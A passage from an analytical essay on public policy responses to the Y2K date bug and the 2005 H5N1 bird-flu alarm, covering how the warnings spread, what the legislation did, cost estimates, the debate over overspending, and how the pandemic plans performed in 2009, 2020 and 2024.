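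Windowing was cheaper because it was a less complete fix. A system with a pivot of 30 reads a birth year of 1925, stored as "25", as 2025, so the method doesn't suit records of the very old. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), adds that the problem returns when the pivot year arrives, and that systems with different pivots can misread each other's dates. If one system uses 30 and another uses 50, the first reads "40" as 1940 and the second reads it as 2040.

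GAO called the problem "not technically challenging" but massive. Agencies had to list their systems, find the dates in them and decide which systems mattered most. They then had to check that the repaired systems still worked together, and GAO expected testing to take more than a year and over half the money.

### How the warning reached governments

Programmers had known about the fault for a long time. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer, noticed the two-digit years when he began work as an operator at IBM in 1977. His managers told him that nothing would happen for another 23 years, so he should relax, and he did. In 1993 he published "Doomsday 2000", a three-page article on what simple date calculations would do, and in 1996 he testified before the US Congress and the Canadian parliament. In March of that year Garamone (1996), in *Paying a 53-Million-Minute Phone Charge*, told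 readers of the Defense Department's news service that government computer experts had known of the problem for years. (Fifty-three million minutes is about a century, which is how long a call across midnight might appear to last.)

American officials had started to organise by then. A federal working group first met in late 1995. In April 1996 a House subcommittee under Stephen Horn, a California Republican, held the first congressional hearing on the subject, and soon began publishing report cards that graded each agency's progress. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of the whole effort, the Energy Department found that the grades got its senior managers' attention. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked the Congressional Research Service for a study in 1996 and urged President Clinton to put an aide in charge.

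Clinton took about two years to do so. Meanwhile, GAO put Y2K on its list of high-risk federal problems in February 1997, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began to measure progress. In May 1997 OMB found that only 21 per cent of the mission-critical systems in the 24 main departments and agencies were ready. By August only half of the 24 had finished assessing what they needed to repair.

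In January 1998 Clinton raised Y2K with his cabinet. On 4 February he created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, under John Koskinen, a special assistant to the president. In April the Senate voted unanimously to set up its special committee, chaired by Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican who had been pressing financial regulators about the problem for a year. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes him in June 1998 as not knowing whether the result would be "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession.

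Just after the rollover, Koskinen said that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, "the world as we knew it would end". His council had little time for new regulation and relied on persuasion. It set up more than 20 working groups, each led by a federal agency and including an industry's trade associations, so that electricity companies, for example, could share what they had learned about particular equipment. It also recruited over 20 chief executives and heads of public bodies as advisers, and ran campaigns aimed at small businesses.

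Preparations abroad were less advanced at first. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and Koskinen thought that half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended the next meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had a serious national programme. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the World Bank funded under UN auspices, passed information between them.

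### A deadline in place of an event

None of these steps was a focusing event. People who already took the problem seriously held the hearings and wrote the reports. De Jager's article may have persuaded some of them, but it appeared three years before the first hearing. Small failures occurred before 2000, and in surveys over 70 per cent of American companies reported at least one. The public heard about almost none of these failures, because companies fixed them quickly and had no reason to announce them.

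Commentators predicted failures on 1 January 1999 and on 9 September 1999, a date that some programs might confuse with an end-of-file code of nines. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), John Quiggin, an Australian economist and the best-known critic of the Y2K programmes, points out that neither date caused any incident and that this did not calm people. If attention had depended on events, it should have fallen in 1999, but governments worked harder than ever.

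The deadline is a better explanation, though the date alone was not enough. De Jager's managers knew the date in 1977 and saw it as a reason to wait. People began to act when the consequences would fall within their own time in office and the repairs would take most of the time left. OMB counted 21 per cent of critical federal systems as ready in May 1997 and 99.9 per cent in December 1999. Even so, only 13 of the 24 departments and agencies met the government's own target of March 1999. In June 1999 a House subcommittee found only two of 43 essential federal programmes fully ready, according to Democracy Now!'s *Y2K Computer Bug*.

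A known date also makes it clear in advance who will be blamed. Officials could not plead surprise, the excuse that DeLeo and colleagues linked to influential events. They acted on Y2K anyway, presumably because they expected to be in their jobs when the date came. Anne Reed, the chief information officer of the Agriculture Department, says in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) that the breakthrough came when managers realised that their programmes would stop and that they would have to answer for it. An asteroid survey has no such date, so a NASA manager could neglect it for a whole career without consequences.

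Y2K was also easier to manage than most future dangers. An agency could count its systems, count those it had repaired and publish the percentage. *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, in The Canberra Times, reports that the Australian Treasury noted that, unlike most economic shocks, "the timing of Y2K is known precisely", and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence. OMB told GAO that Y2K, a finite problem with a fixed deadline, was much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing, and that the approach used for Y2K might not work there. GAO partly disagreed because it thought strong central leadership would help with both.

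Still, Quiggin argues that by the time the deadline drew politicians' interest, it was too late for a cheap and complete repair. An agency that had adopted four-digit years as it bought new systems in the 1980s would have spent very little.

### Disclosure, liability and oversight

By 1998 the Y2K programmes needed information that companies were reluctant to share. A manufacturer knew which of its products would fail, but if it declared one safe and was wrong, its customers might sue. Competitors who pooled test results also worried about antitrust law, although the Justice Department said in 1998 that sharing information to solve the problem did not in itself raise an antitrust issue.

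Bennett introduced a bill on 30 July 1998 to remove these obstacles. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent, and Clinton signed it as the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act on 19 October. The act limited companies' liability for statements about Y2K made in good faith and eased the antitrust worry. That month Congress also appropriated $3.35 billion in emergency money for federal repairs, including $1.1 billion for defence.

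The liability law was more contentious, because it affected people who had suffered losses. In March 1999 the Senate committee held a hearing on whether "a wave of litigation" would follow the date change. *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* (Nunno 1999), a briefing for Congress, listed limits on liability among the measures that members might consider. The Y2K Act became law on 20 July 1999. It set procedures and limits for civil suits over date failures, to discourage frivolous claims and get the parties to repair the fault before going to court. Some cases did follow, and LegiStorm lists a September 2000 GAO review of the federal and state cases that invoked the act. But most large organisations had decided how much to spend long before July 1999, and they expected lawsuits when they did so.

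Auditors played a large part in keeping agencies to their plans. GAO issued more than 160 reports and testimonies on Y2K, along with guides that agencies used as checklists. Auditors in other countries examined their own governments' Y2K work, as in the Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Year 2000 Problem*.

Regulators had the most influence where they already supervised an industry closely. In February and April 1997 Bennett and his fellow senator Alfonse D'Amato wrote to the six federal regulators of financial institutions, asking how ready the regulators and the firms they supervised were. The answers worried Bennett enough to hold a hearing that July. In November he introduced a bill to make listed companies disclose their readiness. The Securities and Exchange Commission responded by reminding companies that its existing anti-fraud rules already covered Y2K disclosure,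 and it later took action against brokers who failed to report on their preparations. No agency supervised small chemical producers as closely. Companies also checked one another, with banks assessing the telephone companies and telephone companies assessing the power companies, since none of them could work without the others.

### What it cost and what failed

There was no agreed method for estimating the cost, and many organisations allowed a dollar per line of code. In the table below, the early federal estimate comes from Relias Media's *"Millennium Bug" can make you sick*, the Australian figure from Quiggin, and the others from the Senate committee's final report.

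| Who made the estimate | What it covered | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies, early estimate | Federal government, fiscal years 1996 to 2000 | $2.3 billion |
| Office of Management and Budget | Federal government | $8.34 billion |
| US Commerce Department | American government and business | About $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150 billion to $225 billion |
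| International Data Corporation | World | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |
| Australian government | Australia | A$12 billion |

The federal figure, which more than tripled, is the most reliable because OMB collected it from agencies. Gartner had an interest in a high estimate because it was advising clients on Y2K. Quiggin doubts the Australian total, although it would strengthen his case. He points out that the national government, which worked more systematically than anyone else in the country, spent only about A$544 million.

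The totals also include spending that would have happened anyway. The Commerce Department noted that some organisations had bought new systems earlier than planned, and the Senate committee found that much of the money came from existing computer budgets. The amount the world spent because of the fault, with no other benefit, must have been smaller than any of the worldwide figures.

Many systems failed after midnight on 1 January 2000, but most of the failures were trivial, such as the shutdown of 800 slot machines in Delaware. The most serious US failure was in the ground station for a military intelligence satellite system, which could not process data after midnight Greenwich Mean Time. The Defense Department switched to backup procedures and restored the system on 3 January. A system that warns airports of dangerous wind shear failed at eight sites for about two hours, and GAO noted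 that this could have mattered in bad weather. By mid-February Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, had received more than 50,000 claims with dates of service in 1900 or 2099.

The Senate committee collected similar reports from dozens of countries. A court system in Bari, in southern Italy, erased its data for 1999. Some English birth certificates recorded the year as 1900, and a Ukrainian nuclear plant reportedly lost 45 per cent of its output. The committee took these reports from news services and other sources it considered reliable, but it could not verify each one or be sure Y2K was the cause. The list includes no deaths.

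Some of the failures came from the repairs. The emergency telephone system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down during Y2K tests on 29 December. In Milwaukee the telephone company updated its software to prepare for the date and introduced so many errors into the government listings that it had to reprint them.

### The dispute over overspending

Quiggin accepts that the fault was real and that a few critical systems needed repair in advance. He criticizes governments in the English-speaking countries for trying to check everything, when software errors are usually repaired only after something breaks. He argues that this approach, which he calls "fix on failure", would have been the right policy for most systems.

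His main evidence comes from countries and firms that did little to prepare. Italy was thought to be the worst prepared of the rich countries. Its official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the body's head estimated that year that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Little went wrong there, or at the many small American firms that surveys had found unprepared.

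Quiggin also noted that organisations whose financial year 2000 began in 1999 had already had to handle the new dates, and they reported no critical failures. Gartner had forecast that 35 per cent of all failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since there were no critical failures in 1999, he reasoned, the same ratio implied none in 2000. He was also sceptical about failures in "embedded systems", the chips that control equipment such as lifts and pumps. A device's clock resets when it loses power even briefly, such as during a battery change, so a device that depended on the right date would have failed long before.

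Chip testing supports him. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail. Analysis in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001 per cent, at least two thousand times lower.

Quiggin argues that intelligent people overspent to avoid blame. A manager who proposed waiting would get little credit for the savings if nothing broke, and could be fired or lose a lawsuit if something did. Repairing everything was safe either way, because a quiet New Year would look like success. Juries in the United States are hard on organisations that knowingly ignore a small risk, and other English-speaking countries have a somewhat similar legal tradition, which might explain why Italy behaved differently. Consultants profited, but he thinks they amplified the alarm more than they caused it.

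Defenders of the spending have three replies. The first is that the unprepared countries had less that could go wrong. The Senate committee argued that the United States had to spend more because it had a quarter of the world's computers and more connections between them. Quiggin grants this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that if the official account of the fault were right, the places with the oldest systems should have had the worst trouble.

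Defenders also say that the latecomers benefited from other people's work. Multinational companies repaired their foreign offices, and by 1999 a country could use American diagnostic software and published lists of faulty products. The committee concluded that outsiders had underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999, and that many organisations had wound back their computers' clocks, which postponed the problem. Quiggin replies that if copying was so effective, Australia should have done it too.

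The remaining reply is that many failures went unreported. Bennett told the Senate that people abroad were "simply embarrassed", according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had described some. The official counts are therefore too low, but that hardly supports spending more, because if firms could repair their faults before anyone noticed, fixing on failure had worked.

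### What a quiet New Year can prove

The argument over whether the danger was real or exaggerated has continued because both views predict a quiet New Year, a problem known as the preparedness paradox. Suppose, using invented figures, that a quiet New Year had a 90 per cent chance if the danger was real and repairs were thorough, and a 99 per cent chance if the danger was exaggerated. The quiet New Year would then favour the sceptics by only 99 to 90, which is close to no evidence at all. Officials who waste money can also use the paradox to defend themselves, because they can always credit their programme with preventing a disaster.

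Evidence about whether the danger was real has to come from countries and firms that did not prepare. If an unprepared country would have avoided major failures only one time in ten had the danger been real, the absence of such failures there favours the sceptics by about ten to one. The dispute therefore depends on how unprepared Italy and the small firms were. Quiggin acknowledges that Italy worked on its critical systems, though most advocates of a serious effort considered this work inadequate. Because Italy did roughly what he recommends, its experience is good evidence that a narrower programme would have been enough elsewhere, but it cannot show what would have happened to a country that repaired nothing.

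The failures that occurred come closer to a controlled comparison. American shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software charged customers twice, while those with the upgrade generally did not. Most of the faulty Medicare claims came from providers that had not updated their systems. So the fault was real, and repairs prevented failures. The damage was modest, and owners could repair it within days because a supplier had already written the upgrade and the rest of the economy was working normally. Nobody knows what would have happened if banks, power companies and tax offices had all been searching for their own faults in the same week.

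On this evidence, repairing the large old systems for payments, benefits and defence was probably worth the money, but much of the effort on chips and small businesses was not. It is impossible to say how the hundreds of billions divide between the two. Some of the waste was hard to avoid at the time, because the chip results arrived at the very end of 1999, and Quiggin's case rests partly on what people could observe during that year, after many federal agencies had finished their critical repairs.

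Governments could have narrowed the uncertainty by studying the results, but they showed little interest. The Australian government accounted for its programme in 17 pages and the President's Council in about 30, and neither compared costs with benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin finds in *Y2K* that hardly anyone has changed their mind and that almost no peer-reviewed research has tried to settle the question.

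### After the deadline

The Y2K effort began because of a fixed date and ended soon after it passed. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the international centre was due to close the next day. Governments closed their Y2K programmes within months, though they had planned to continue them for years. The two American laws applied only to Y2K, so they created no lasting duty to maintain software.

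GAO tried to make this kind of leadership permanent. It proposed that Congress consider creating a chief information officer for the whole federal government, who would lead work on computing in general as Koskinen had led work on the Y2K problem. OMB objected that its deputy director already had the necessary powers. GAO replied that the deputy director also had many other duties, and in September 2000 it complained that nobody had kept up the same focused leadership.

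The lasting effects were mostly inside organisations. Many had replaced obsolete systems, and others had written proper documentation for the first time. The Defense Department, which had not known how many critical systems it had, now had a list of them. The Senate committee hoped that the partnerships between government and industry would be useful against computer attacks, which it regarded as the next great challenge.

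It also warned that organisations still had to replace their temporary repairs with permanent ones. A program that still uses a pivot year of 30 will treat 1 January 2030 as 1 January 1930.

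## H5N1 bird flu and the pandemic plans of 2005

On 1 November 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for the next influenza pandemic. Unlike the Y2K failures, it had no known date, and nobody could say which virus would cause it. The virus that worried Bush, H5N1 bird flu, had killed about 60 people in two years, all in South-East Asia, and nobody had found it in the United States, even in birds.

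### Why a rare infection alarmed experts

Influenza viruses carry two proteins on their surface, haemagglutinin (H) and neuraminidase (N), and a name such as H5N1 shows which version of each a virus has. The strains that circulate among people change only slightly each year, so healthy adults keep some immunity to them. Occasionally a strain appears to which almost nobody is immune, usually because two viruses have infected the same host and exchanged some of their eight gene segments, a process called reassortment. If the new strain also spreads easily between people, it causes a pandemic, as happened in 1918, 1957 and 1968.

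H5N1 infected 18 people in Hong Kong in 1997 and killed six. It was the first bird flu virus known to have passed directly from birds to people. Officials culled the poultry flocks and the virus seemed to disappear, but it returned in 2003. *Pandemic Influenza*, a briefing for Congress (Lister 2005), reports 122 confirmed cases and 62 deaths from then until 1 November 2005, in Cambodia, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam.

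About half of the known patients had therefore died. In 1918 roughly 2 per cent of infected Americans did, if a third of the population caught the disease and 675,000 people died of it, as American officials estimated. Laboratories mostly test people who are ill enough to go to hospital, so the true death rate for H5N1 was probably lower. But a rate ten times lower would still have been more than double that of 1918. The patients' ages were also a bad sign. A WHO (2007) summary reports that 90 per cent of the first 205 confirmed cases were under 40, and the 1918 virus had been unusually deadly to young adults. (The pattern could also mean that children and young adults handled more sick poultry.)

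The World Health Organization (WHO) held that a pandemic virus had to be new, cause disease in people, and keep spreading from person to person. H5N1 met the first two conditions. WHO placed it in phase 3 of a six-phase scale, meaning that people caught the virus but passed it on rarely, if at all. Small clusters of human transmission would move it to phase 4 and larger ones to phase 5, so investigators closely examined any family with more than one case. CIDRAP News' *H5N1's human toll rises, poultry outbreaks plague several countries* (2005) described a Thai boy whose father had died of bird flu and an Indonesian boy whose uncle had. WHO did not attribute either infection to the relative.

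To cause a pandemic, the virus had to become better at multiplying in the human nose and throat, from which flu spreads. It could do so through gradual mutation or through reassortment, exchanging genes with a human flu virus in someone infected with both. Nobody could estimate the chance of either, but governments still had to decide how much to spend preparing for a pandemic that might kill tens of millions of people.

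### The autumn of 2005

The United States began preparing before most of the alarm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Influenza* (2007), the Bush administration asked for $100 million to secure vaccine supplies in February 2003, before the outbreaks at the end of that year, and Congress granted half. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft pandemic plan in August 2004. That October the country lost half its injectable flu vaccine for the winter because of a failure at one factory, and Congress granted the next request in full. In July 2005 the administration asked for another $150 million to stockpile antiviral drugs and trial vaccines against H5N1, and its November request was 47 times as large.

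Between the two requests, Bush spent August at his ranch in Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Salts His Summer With Eclectic Reading List* reported that he had taken three books with him, including *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. Fran Townsend, his homeland security adviser, recalled in Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005* that he gave her the book when he returned and told her the country needed a national strategy. She was busy with terrorism and hurricanes and did not see why she should take on influenza as well. Bush replied that a pandemic might not come during their time in office, but the country needed the plan.

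Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August, and the slow federal response badly damaged Bush's reputation. In mid-September he announced at the United Nations an international partnership whose members would share information and virus samples during an outbreak. Later that month the UN appointed David Nabarro, a senior WHO official, to coordinate its work on influenza. On 29 September Nabarro said that a pandemic could kill 5 million to 150 million people, depending on how well governments prepared (United Nations, *Press Conference by UN System Senior Coordinator for Avian, Human Influenza*, 2005).

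The estimate of 150 million deaths made headlines, and WHO tried to play it down. A spokesman told reporters in Geneva that countries should prepare for 7.4 million deaths, according to the New Zealand Herald's *WHO plays down bird flu warning*. He did not say that 150 million was wrong, and scientists' predictions ran from less than 2 million to 360 million. Governments could not decide how much to spend from so wide a range, although even the lowest figure justified some preparation.

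In the last week of September, before the president had sent his request, the Senate voted $3.9 billion for pandemic preparations. On 4 October Bush cited Barry's book at a news conference and suggested that Congress let troops enforce quarantines, according to the Los Angeles Times article *President Cites Flu Epidemic Risk, Suggests Role for Troops*. American law restricts the use of active-duty troops at home, and the response to Katrina had already led people to question those limits.

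The next day the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) announced that its scientists had rebuilt the 1918 virus, using gene sequences that other researchers had pieced together from fragments in victims' preserved tissue. CDC's *Researchers Reconstruct 1918 Pandemic Influenza Virus; Effort Designed to Advance Preparedness* (2005) explains that the work identified the genes that made the virus so harmful. A federal biosecurity advisory board had voted unanimously for publication, but CIDRAP News' *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1* quoted a critic who thought the virus might be the most effective biological weapon known. The research also made H5N1 look more threatening, because the 1918 strain appeared to have been a bird virus that adapted to people without reassortment, and some H5N1 viruses had a few of the same mutations. The reconstruction was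 the closest thing that autumn to a capability demonstration, but it came too late to have prompted the Senate's vote or Bush's remarks.

H5N1 was also reaching birds in Europe. By late October health officials were dealing with infected poultry in Russia, dead swans in Croatia and an infected parrot in a quarantine centre in Essex.

### The request, the money and BARDA

Bush presented his strategy at the National Institutes of Health. According to the White House transcript, *President Outlines Pandemic Influenza Preparations and Response* (2005), he argued that if the government waited for a pandemic to appear, it would be too late to prepare. He did not claim that one was imminent.

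Most of the money was for vaccines. Manufacturers still grew flu vaccine in chicken eggs, a method from the 1950s that would take many months to supply the country, and only one company made flu vaccine in the United States. Bush wanted manufacturers to switch to cell cultures, so that factories could make enough for every American within six months of the start of a pandemic. Until that was possible, the government would stockpile vaccine against the existing H5N1 strain for 20 million people. That vaccine would match a pandemic strain imperfectly but would probably give some protection. The government would also buy more of the antiviral drugs Tamiflu and Relenza. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2005) divided the request as follows.

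| Purpose | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| Developing cell-culture vaccine production | $2.8 billion |
| Buying influenza vaccines | $1.519 billion |
| Stockpiling antiviral drugs | $1.029 billion |
| Developing new treatments and vaccines | $800 million |
| Preparing federal, state and local governments | $644 million |
| Detecting and containing outbreaks abroad | $251 million |

Congress provided $3.8 billion in December 2005 and another $2.3 billion in June 2006. Most of the remaining $1 billion requested was intended for 2008. The first law also funded hurricane relief, and the second funded hurricane recovery and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

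Bush had also asked Congress to protect vaccine makers from lawsuits, which he blamed for driving companies out of the business. The December 2005 law included the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act. It lets the health secretary declare an emergency that shields companies making or distributing vaccines and drugs from most claims, but not those for wilful misconduct. The act provided for a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines but put no money into it. The June 2006 law did not fund compensation either, according to CIDRAP News' *Congress approves $2.3 billion for pandemic readiness* (2006).

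The most durable part of the response was the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which Bush signed in December 2006, a year after the speech. It created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) within HHS. Few companies will pay for large trials of a vaccine against a disease that may never spread, because they may have nobody to sell it to. Under a 2004 law called Project BioShield, the government had promised to buy finished products, but small companies ran out of money before they finished any. BARDA could pay them in stages while they did the work.

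Richard Burr, a Republican senator from North Carolina, had introduced a bill to create such an agency in October 2005. His proposal came out of Congress's worry about biological weapons after the anthrax letters of 2001. He was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, since he had a solution to one problem and could attach it to a second, bird flu.

### Event, indicator or Katrina

Researchers usually treat bird flu as an indicator. DeLeo and colleagues quote Birkland's view that a flu pandemic differs from other disasters because people can anticipate it. The table below combines annual human cases from the WHO's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) with HHS funding for pandemic flu, as identified by the Congressional Research Service. American fiscal years begin the previous October, so the 2006 funding includes the December 2005 grant.

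| Year | Human cases worldwide | Deaths | HHS pandemic flu funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 46 | 32 | $50 million |
| 2005 | 98 | 43 | $182 million |
| 2006 | 115 | 79 | $5,683 million |
| 2007 | 88 | 59 | $100 million |
| 2008 | 44 | 33 | $1,192 million requested |

Congress did not react to the case count alone. Cases rose and fell gradually, and there were nearly as many in 2007 as in 2005, but funding rose thirtyfold in a year and then fell almost to nothing. The drop looks steeper than it was because the $2.3 billion that Congress granted in June 2006 was money the administration had first requested for 2007.

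DeLeo and colleagues tested how well the number of human cases in six outbreaks predicted mentions of infectious diseases in Congress and the press. For each of the 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, they counted the entries in the *Congressional Record*, the official record of debates, and the stories in the *New York Times* that mentioned COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine flu or Ebola. They analyzed the data with negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts that vary widely.

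For bird flu, the coefficient for the *Congressional Record* was 0.318 (standard error 0.1175), which is statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. The coefficient for the *New York Times* was 0.146 (standard error 0.1687), which is not significant. Each describes the effect of one extra standard deviation in cases, which for bird flu was only about eight people in a quarter. DeLeo and colleagues read the first figure as a 32 per cent increase in entries. Coefficients in this kind of model are normally logarithms, so the increase is closer to 37 per cent (e to the power 0.318 is 1.37). The difference is much larger for COVID-19 and the *New York Times*, where they describe a coefficient of 3.394 as an increase of more than 300 per cent, but it implies about thirty times as many stories.

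The estimates are too imprecise to show that Congress followed the bird-flu count and the press did not. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Congress runs from a 9 per cent increase to a 73 per cent increase, and the newspaper's runs from a 17 per cent fall to a 61 per cent rise, so the two overlap widely. The study also counted mentions of all the diseases together, so an entry about SARS in a quarter with many bird-flu cases would strengthen the measured link with bird flu.

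A larger problem is that the model includes only case counts. It leaves out Katrina, the vaccine shortage of 2004 and the president's request, all of which came while bird-flu cases were rising. The correlation fits the view that bird flu was an indicator, but it would probably look much the same if Katrina had been the main cause.

The best evidence for Katrina's influence is an interview in Scoones and Forster's *The International Response to Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2008), a University of Sussex study. A US official told them that criticism over the hurricane had given the White House's work on flu "a sharp edge", because nobody there wanted to face the same again. The official also said that the White House had treated infectious disease as a homeland security issue since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The official was recalling events three years later and may have made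 the story neater than it was, but Bush's proposal to use troops also suggests that Katrina had an influence.

The slow rise in cases probably explains why there was a plan, and Katrina probably explains some of its size and speed. The draft was a year old when the hurricane struck, the administration had already asked for money for vaccines and antivirals in July, and Bush had taken Barry's book on holiday before the storm. Governments in Europe and Asia, which were under no pressure from Katrina, also built up stockpiles. The book mattered too, if Townsend's memory is right, and it fits Kingdon's category of a policymaker's personal experience. Nobody can say how much of the $7 billion was due to each cause. The Senate had voted more than half of that sum before Bush mentioned the book in public, so his reading matters less than many accounts suggest.

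### The international response and affected farmers

Donors met in Beijing in January 2006 and pledged $1.8 billion, including $334 million from the United States. Scoones and Forster estimate that governments and agencies had mobilised over $2 billion of public money by 2008. WHO's members had adopted new International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks, in May 2005. That was before the autumn's alarm, and the members had drawn heavily on their experience with SARS, but Scoones and Forster describe the regulations as a response to the bird flu crisis.

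Culling was the main way to control the disease in birds, and it did the most harm to people who kept a few chickens for food and income. The number of birds lost is uncertain. UN News' *As wild fowl spread avian flu over continents* reported early in 2006 that nearly 200 million had died or been culled, while Scoones and Forster say that governments had culled over two billion by 2008. A tenfold rise in under three years seems unlikely, so one of the figures may be wrong. Either figure would mean heavy losses for millions of households.

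Critics argued that the money mainly served the countries that gave it. A US official told Scoones and Forster that fear of another 1918, not dead chickens, drove the response. Some of their informants also suspected that drug companies had lobbied for the response in order to create new markets. Another informant said that European leaders had used "fake urgency" to bring the European Union's members together. Scoones and Forster complain that planners assumed governments could stamp out each outbreak. That approach suited Europe and Thailand, but in Indonesia, China and Egypt the virus was permanently established in poultry, and farmers needed a way to live with it.

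Some measures also favoured large producers over small ones. In June 2008, after an outbreak, Hong Kong officials proposed spending $128 million to close small poultry businesses and live markets. Traders refused, and sceptics said that only big suppliers and supermarkets would gain. The American budget was similarly unbalanced, with only about 3.5 per cent of Bush's request going to work abroad, where all the human cases were.

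Indonesia protested most strongly. It had 55 of the world's 115 human cases in 2006, and WHO's laboratories passed samples of its viruses to manufacturers, which could then sell the vaccine to rich countries at prices Indonesia could not afford. Indonesia stopped sharing samples around the end of 2006. The dispute led to a 2011 WHO agreement under which manufacturers that use shared viruses contribute money and set aside some vaccine for poorer countries.

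Defenders could point to WHO's view, which Lister reports, that a pandemic would do the most harm in countries that could not make or buy vaccines, and that better influenza laboratories would help those countries control other diseases. Scoones and Forster found that the effort had brought together vets and doctors who had rarely cooperated, and that several Asian governments had become better at controlling outbreaks. Donors probably did set the priorities to suit themselves, and most of the benefit to farmers was a side effect. But a village laboratory that detects a dangerous virus early protects the village as well as the donor. Scoones and Forster rely largely on interviews with officials, which are better evidence of motives than of what farmers lost or gained.

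### How the plans worked in 2009 and 2020

H5N1 has not caused the pandemic that Bush prepared for. But in April 2009, doctors in Mexico and the United States identified a new H1N1 virus, which had come from pigs and spread easily between people. It tested the plans under mild conditions, since it was far less deadly than H5N1.

The antiviral stockpile was ready, and within days HHS began sending about 11 million courses of treatment to the states. The New Republic's *Maybe Bush Did Read All Those Books* quotes Jeffrey Levi, the head of a public health organisation, saying the country was "seeing a payoff" from the Bush administration's investment. It is less clear how much the drugs helped. In 2014 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day. It found no good trial evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital,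 though the trials were too small to settle the matter.

The vaccine came too late because manufacturers were still using eggs, in which the virus grew slowly. In the summer officials had expected up to 120 million doses by mid-October, but by the end of that month the states had access to fewer than 30 million, and the autumn wave was already at its peak. The money spent on cell culture did produce results, but factories take years to build. HHS had helped to pay for one in Holly Springs, North Carolina, which opened in November 2009, and regulators approved the first American flu vaccine made with cell culture three years later.

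Distancing guidance was the cheapest part of the preparations. In February 2007 the CDC advised communities on how to slow a pandemic until a vaccine was ready, partly because researchers had found that American cities that closed schools and banned gatherings early in the 1918 pandemic had lower peak death rates. For the most severe pandemics, it recommended closing schools for up to 12 weeks. During the 2009 H1N1 outbreak, the CDC told schools with cases to close for up to two weeks, then withdrew the advice within days because the illness was mild.

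Good Morning America reported that the government did three years of intense work but did not sustain it. Tom Bossert, a homeland security official under Bush and later Donald Trump, told the programme that it became harder to justify the money, staff and attention as time passed. Some of this decline came while Bush was still in office. In 2007 he vetoed two spending bills that contained $625 million and $764 million for pandemic flu, though he objected mainly to other parts of them.

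COVID-19 was the more serious test. Tamiflu and flu vaccines don't work against coronaviruses. Bush had warned in 2005 that masks would run short. In 2009, officials distributed about 85 million N95 masks, which filter out fine particles, from the national stockpile. Most were never replaced, so hospitals ran short in the spring of 2020.

The legal and institutional measures were more useful because they did not depend on which virus came. The health secretary issued a PREP Act declaration in March 2020. BARDA paid for much of the development of Moderna's vaccine and, through Operation Warp Speed, for several others. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Much of the credit belongs to research on messenger RNA (mRNA), which can give the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. Hardly anyone was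 proposing mRNA for vaccines in 2005, but when the pandemic came, officials already had an agency that could fund the work.

The 2007 guidance, which CDC updated in 2017, had a more mixed record. It gave states a list of measures to use, and states closed nearly all schools in March 2020. But its writers were planning for influenza, which is spread mainly by children, and they expected closures to last weeks, while many American schools did not fully reopen for a year.

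### Cattle, farm workers and the cancelled vaccine

In March 2024, the US Department of Agriculture found H5N1 in dairy cows in Texas and Kansas. Scientists had not expected the virus to spread among cattle. It spread mainly through milk and milking equipment, and by the end of 2025 it had reached more than a thousand herds in at least 17 states.

By early 2025 the CDC had counted 70 human infections in the United States. Most were in people who worked with dairy cows or poultry, and most were mild, often causing only sore eyes. One patient, in Louisiana, died in January 2025. The CDC found no spread from person to person, the step toward a pandemic that had also been missing in 2005.

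In 2005, Bush asked for $7.1 billion when no American had caught the virus. In 2024, the federal government moved in small steps even though infected herds were crossing state lines. In April it ordered farmers to test milking cows before sending them to another state, but nationwide testing of milk did not begin until December. HHS added to its stock of conventional H5 vaccine, with a target of 10 million doses, and in July gave Moderna $176 million to develop an mRNA vaccine against pandemic flu. HHS added about $590 million in January 2025, days before President Biden left office.

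The difference was partly due to the death rate. About half the known patients died in 2005, compared with one in 70 in the American outbreak, so officials could reasonably be less afraid of the second virus. Politics also mattered. Bird flu in 2005 threatened no organised American industry, and vaccine makers stood to gain from the response. In the later outbreak, dairy farmers had good reasons to avoid testing, since their cows usually recovered and a positive result could stop them moving animals. Many farm workers were immigrants who feared losing their wages or attracting the authorities' attention. The government did compensate farmers for much of the milk they lost, which was more than most poultry keepers in Asia had received for their birds. COVID-19 had also made pandemic measures a partisan subject, and no president took up the cause as Bush had.

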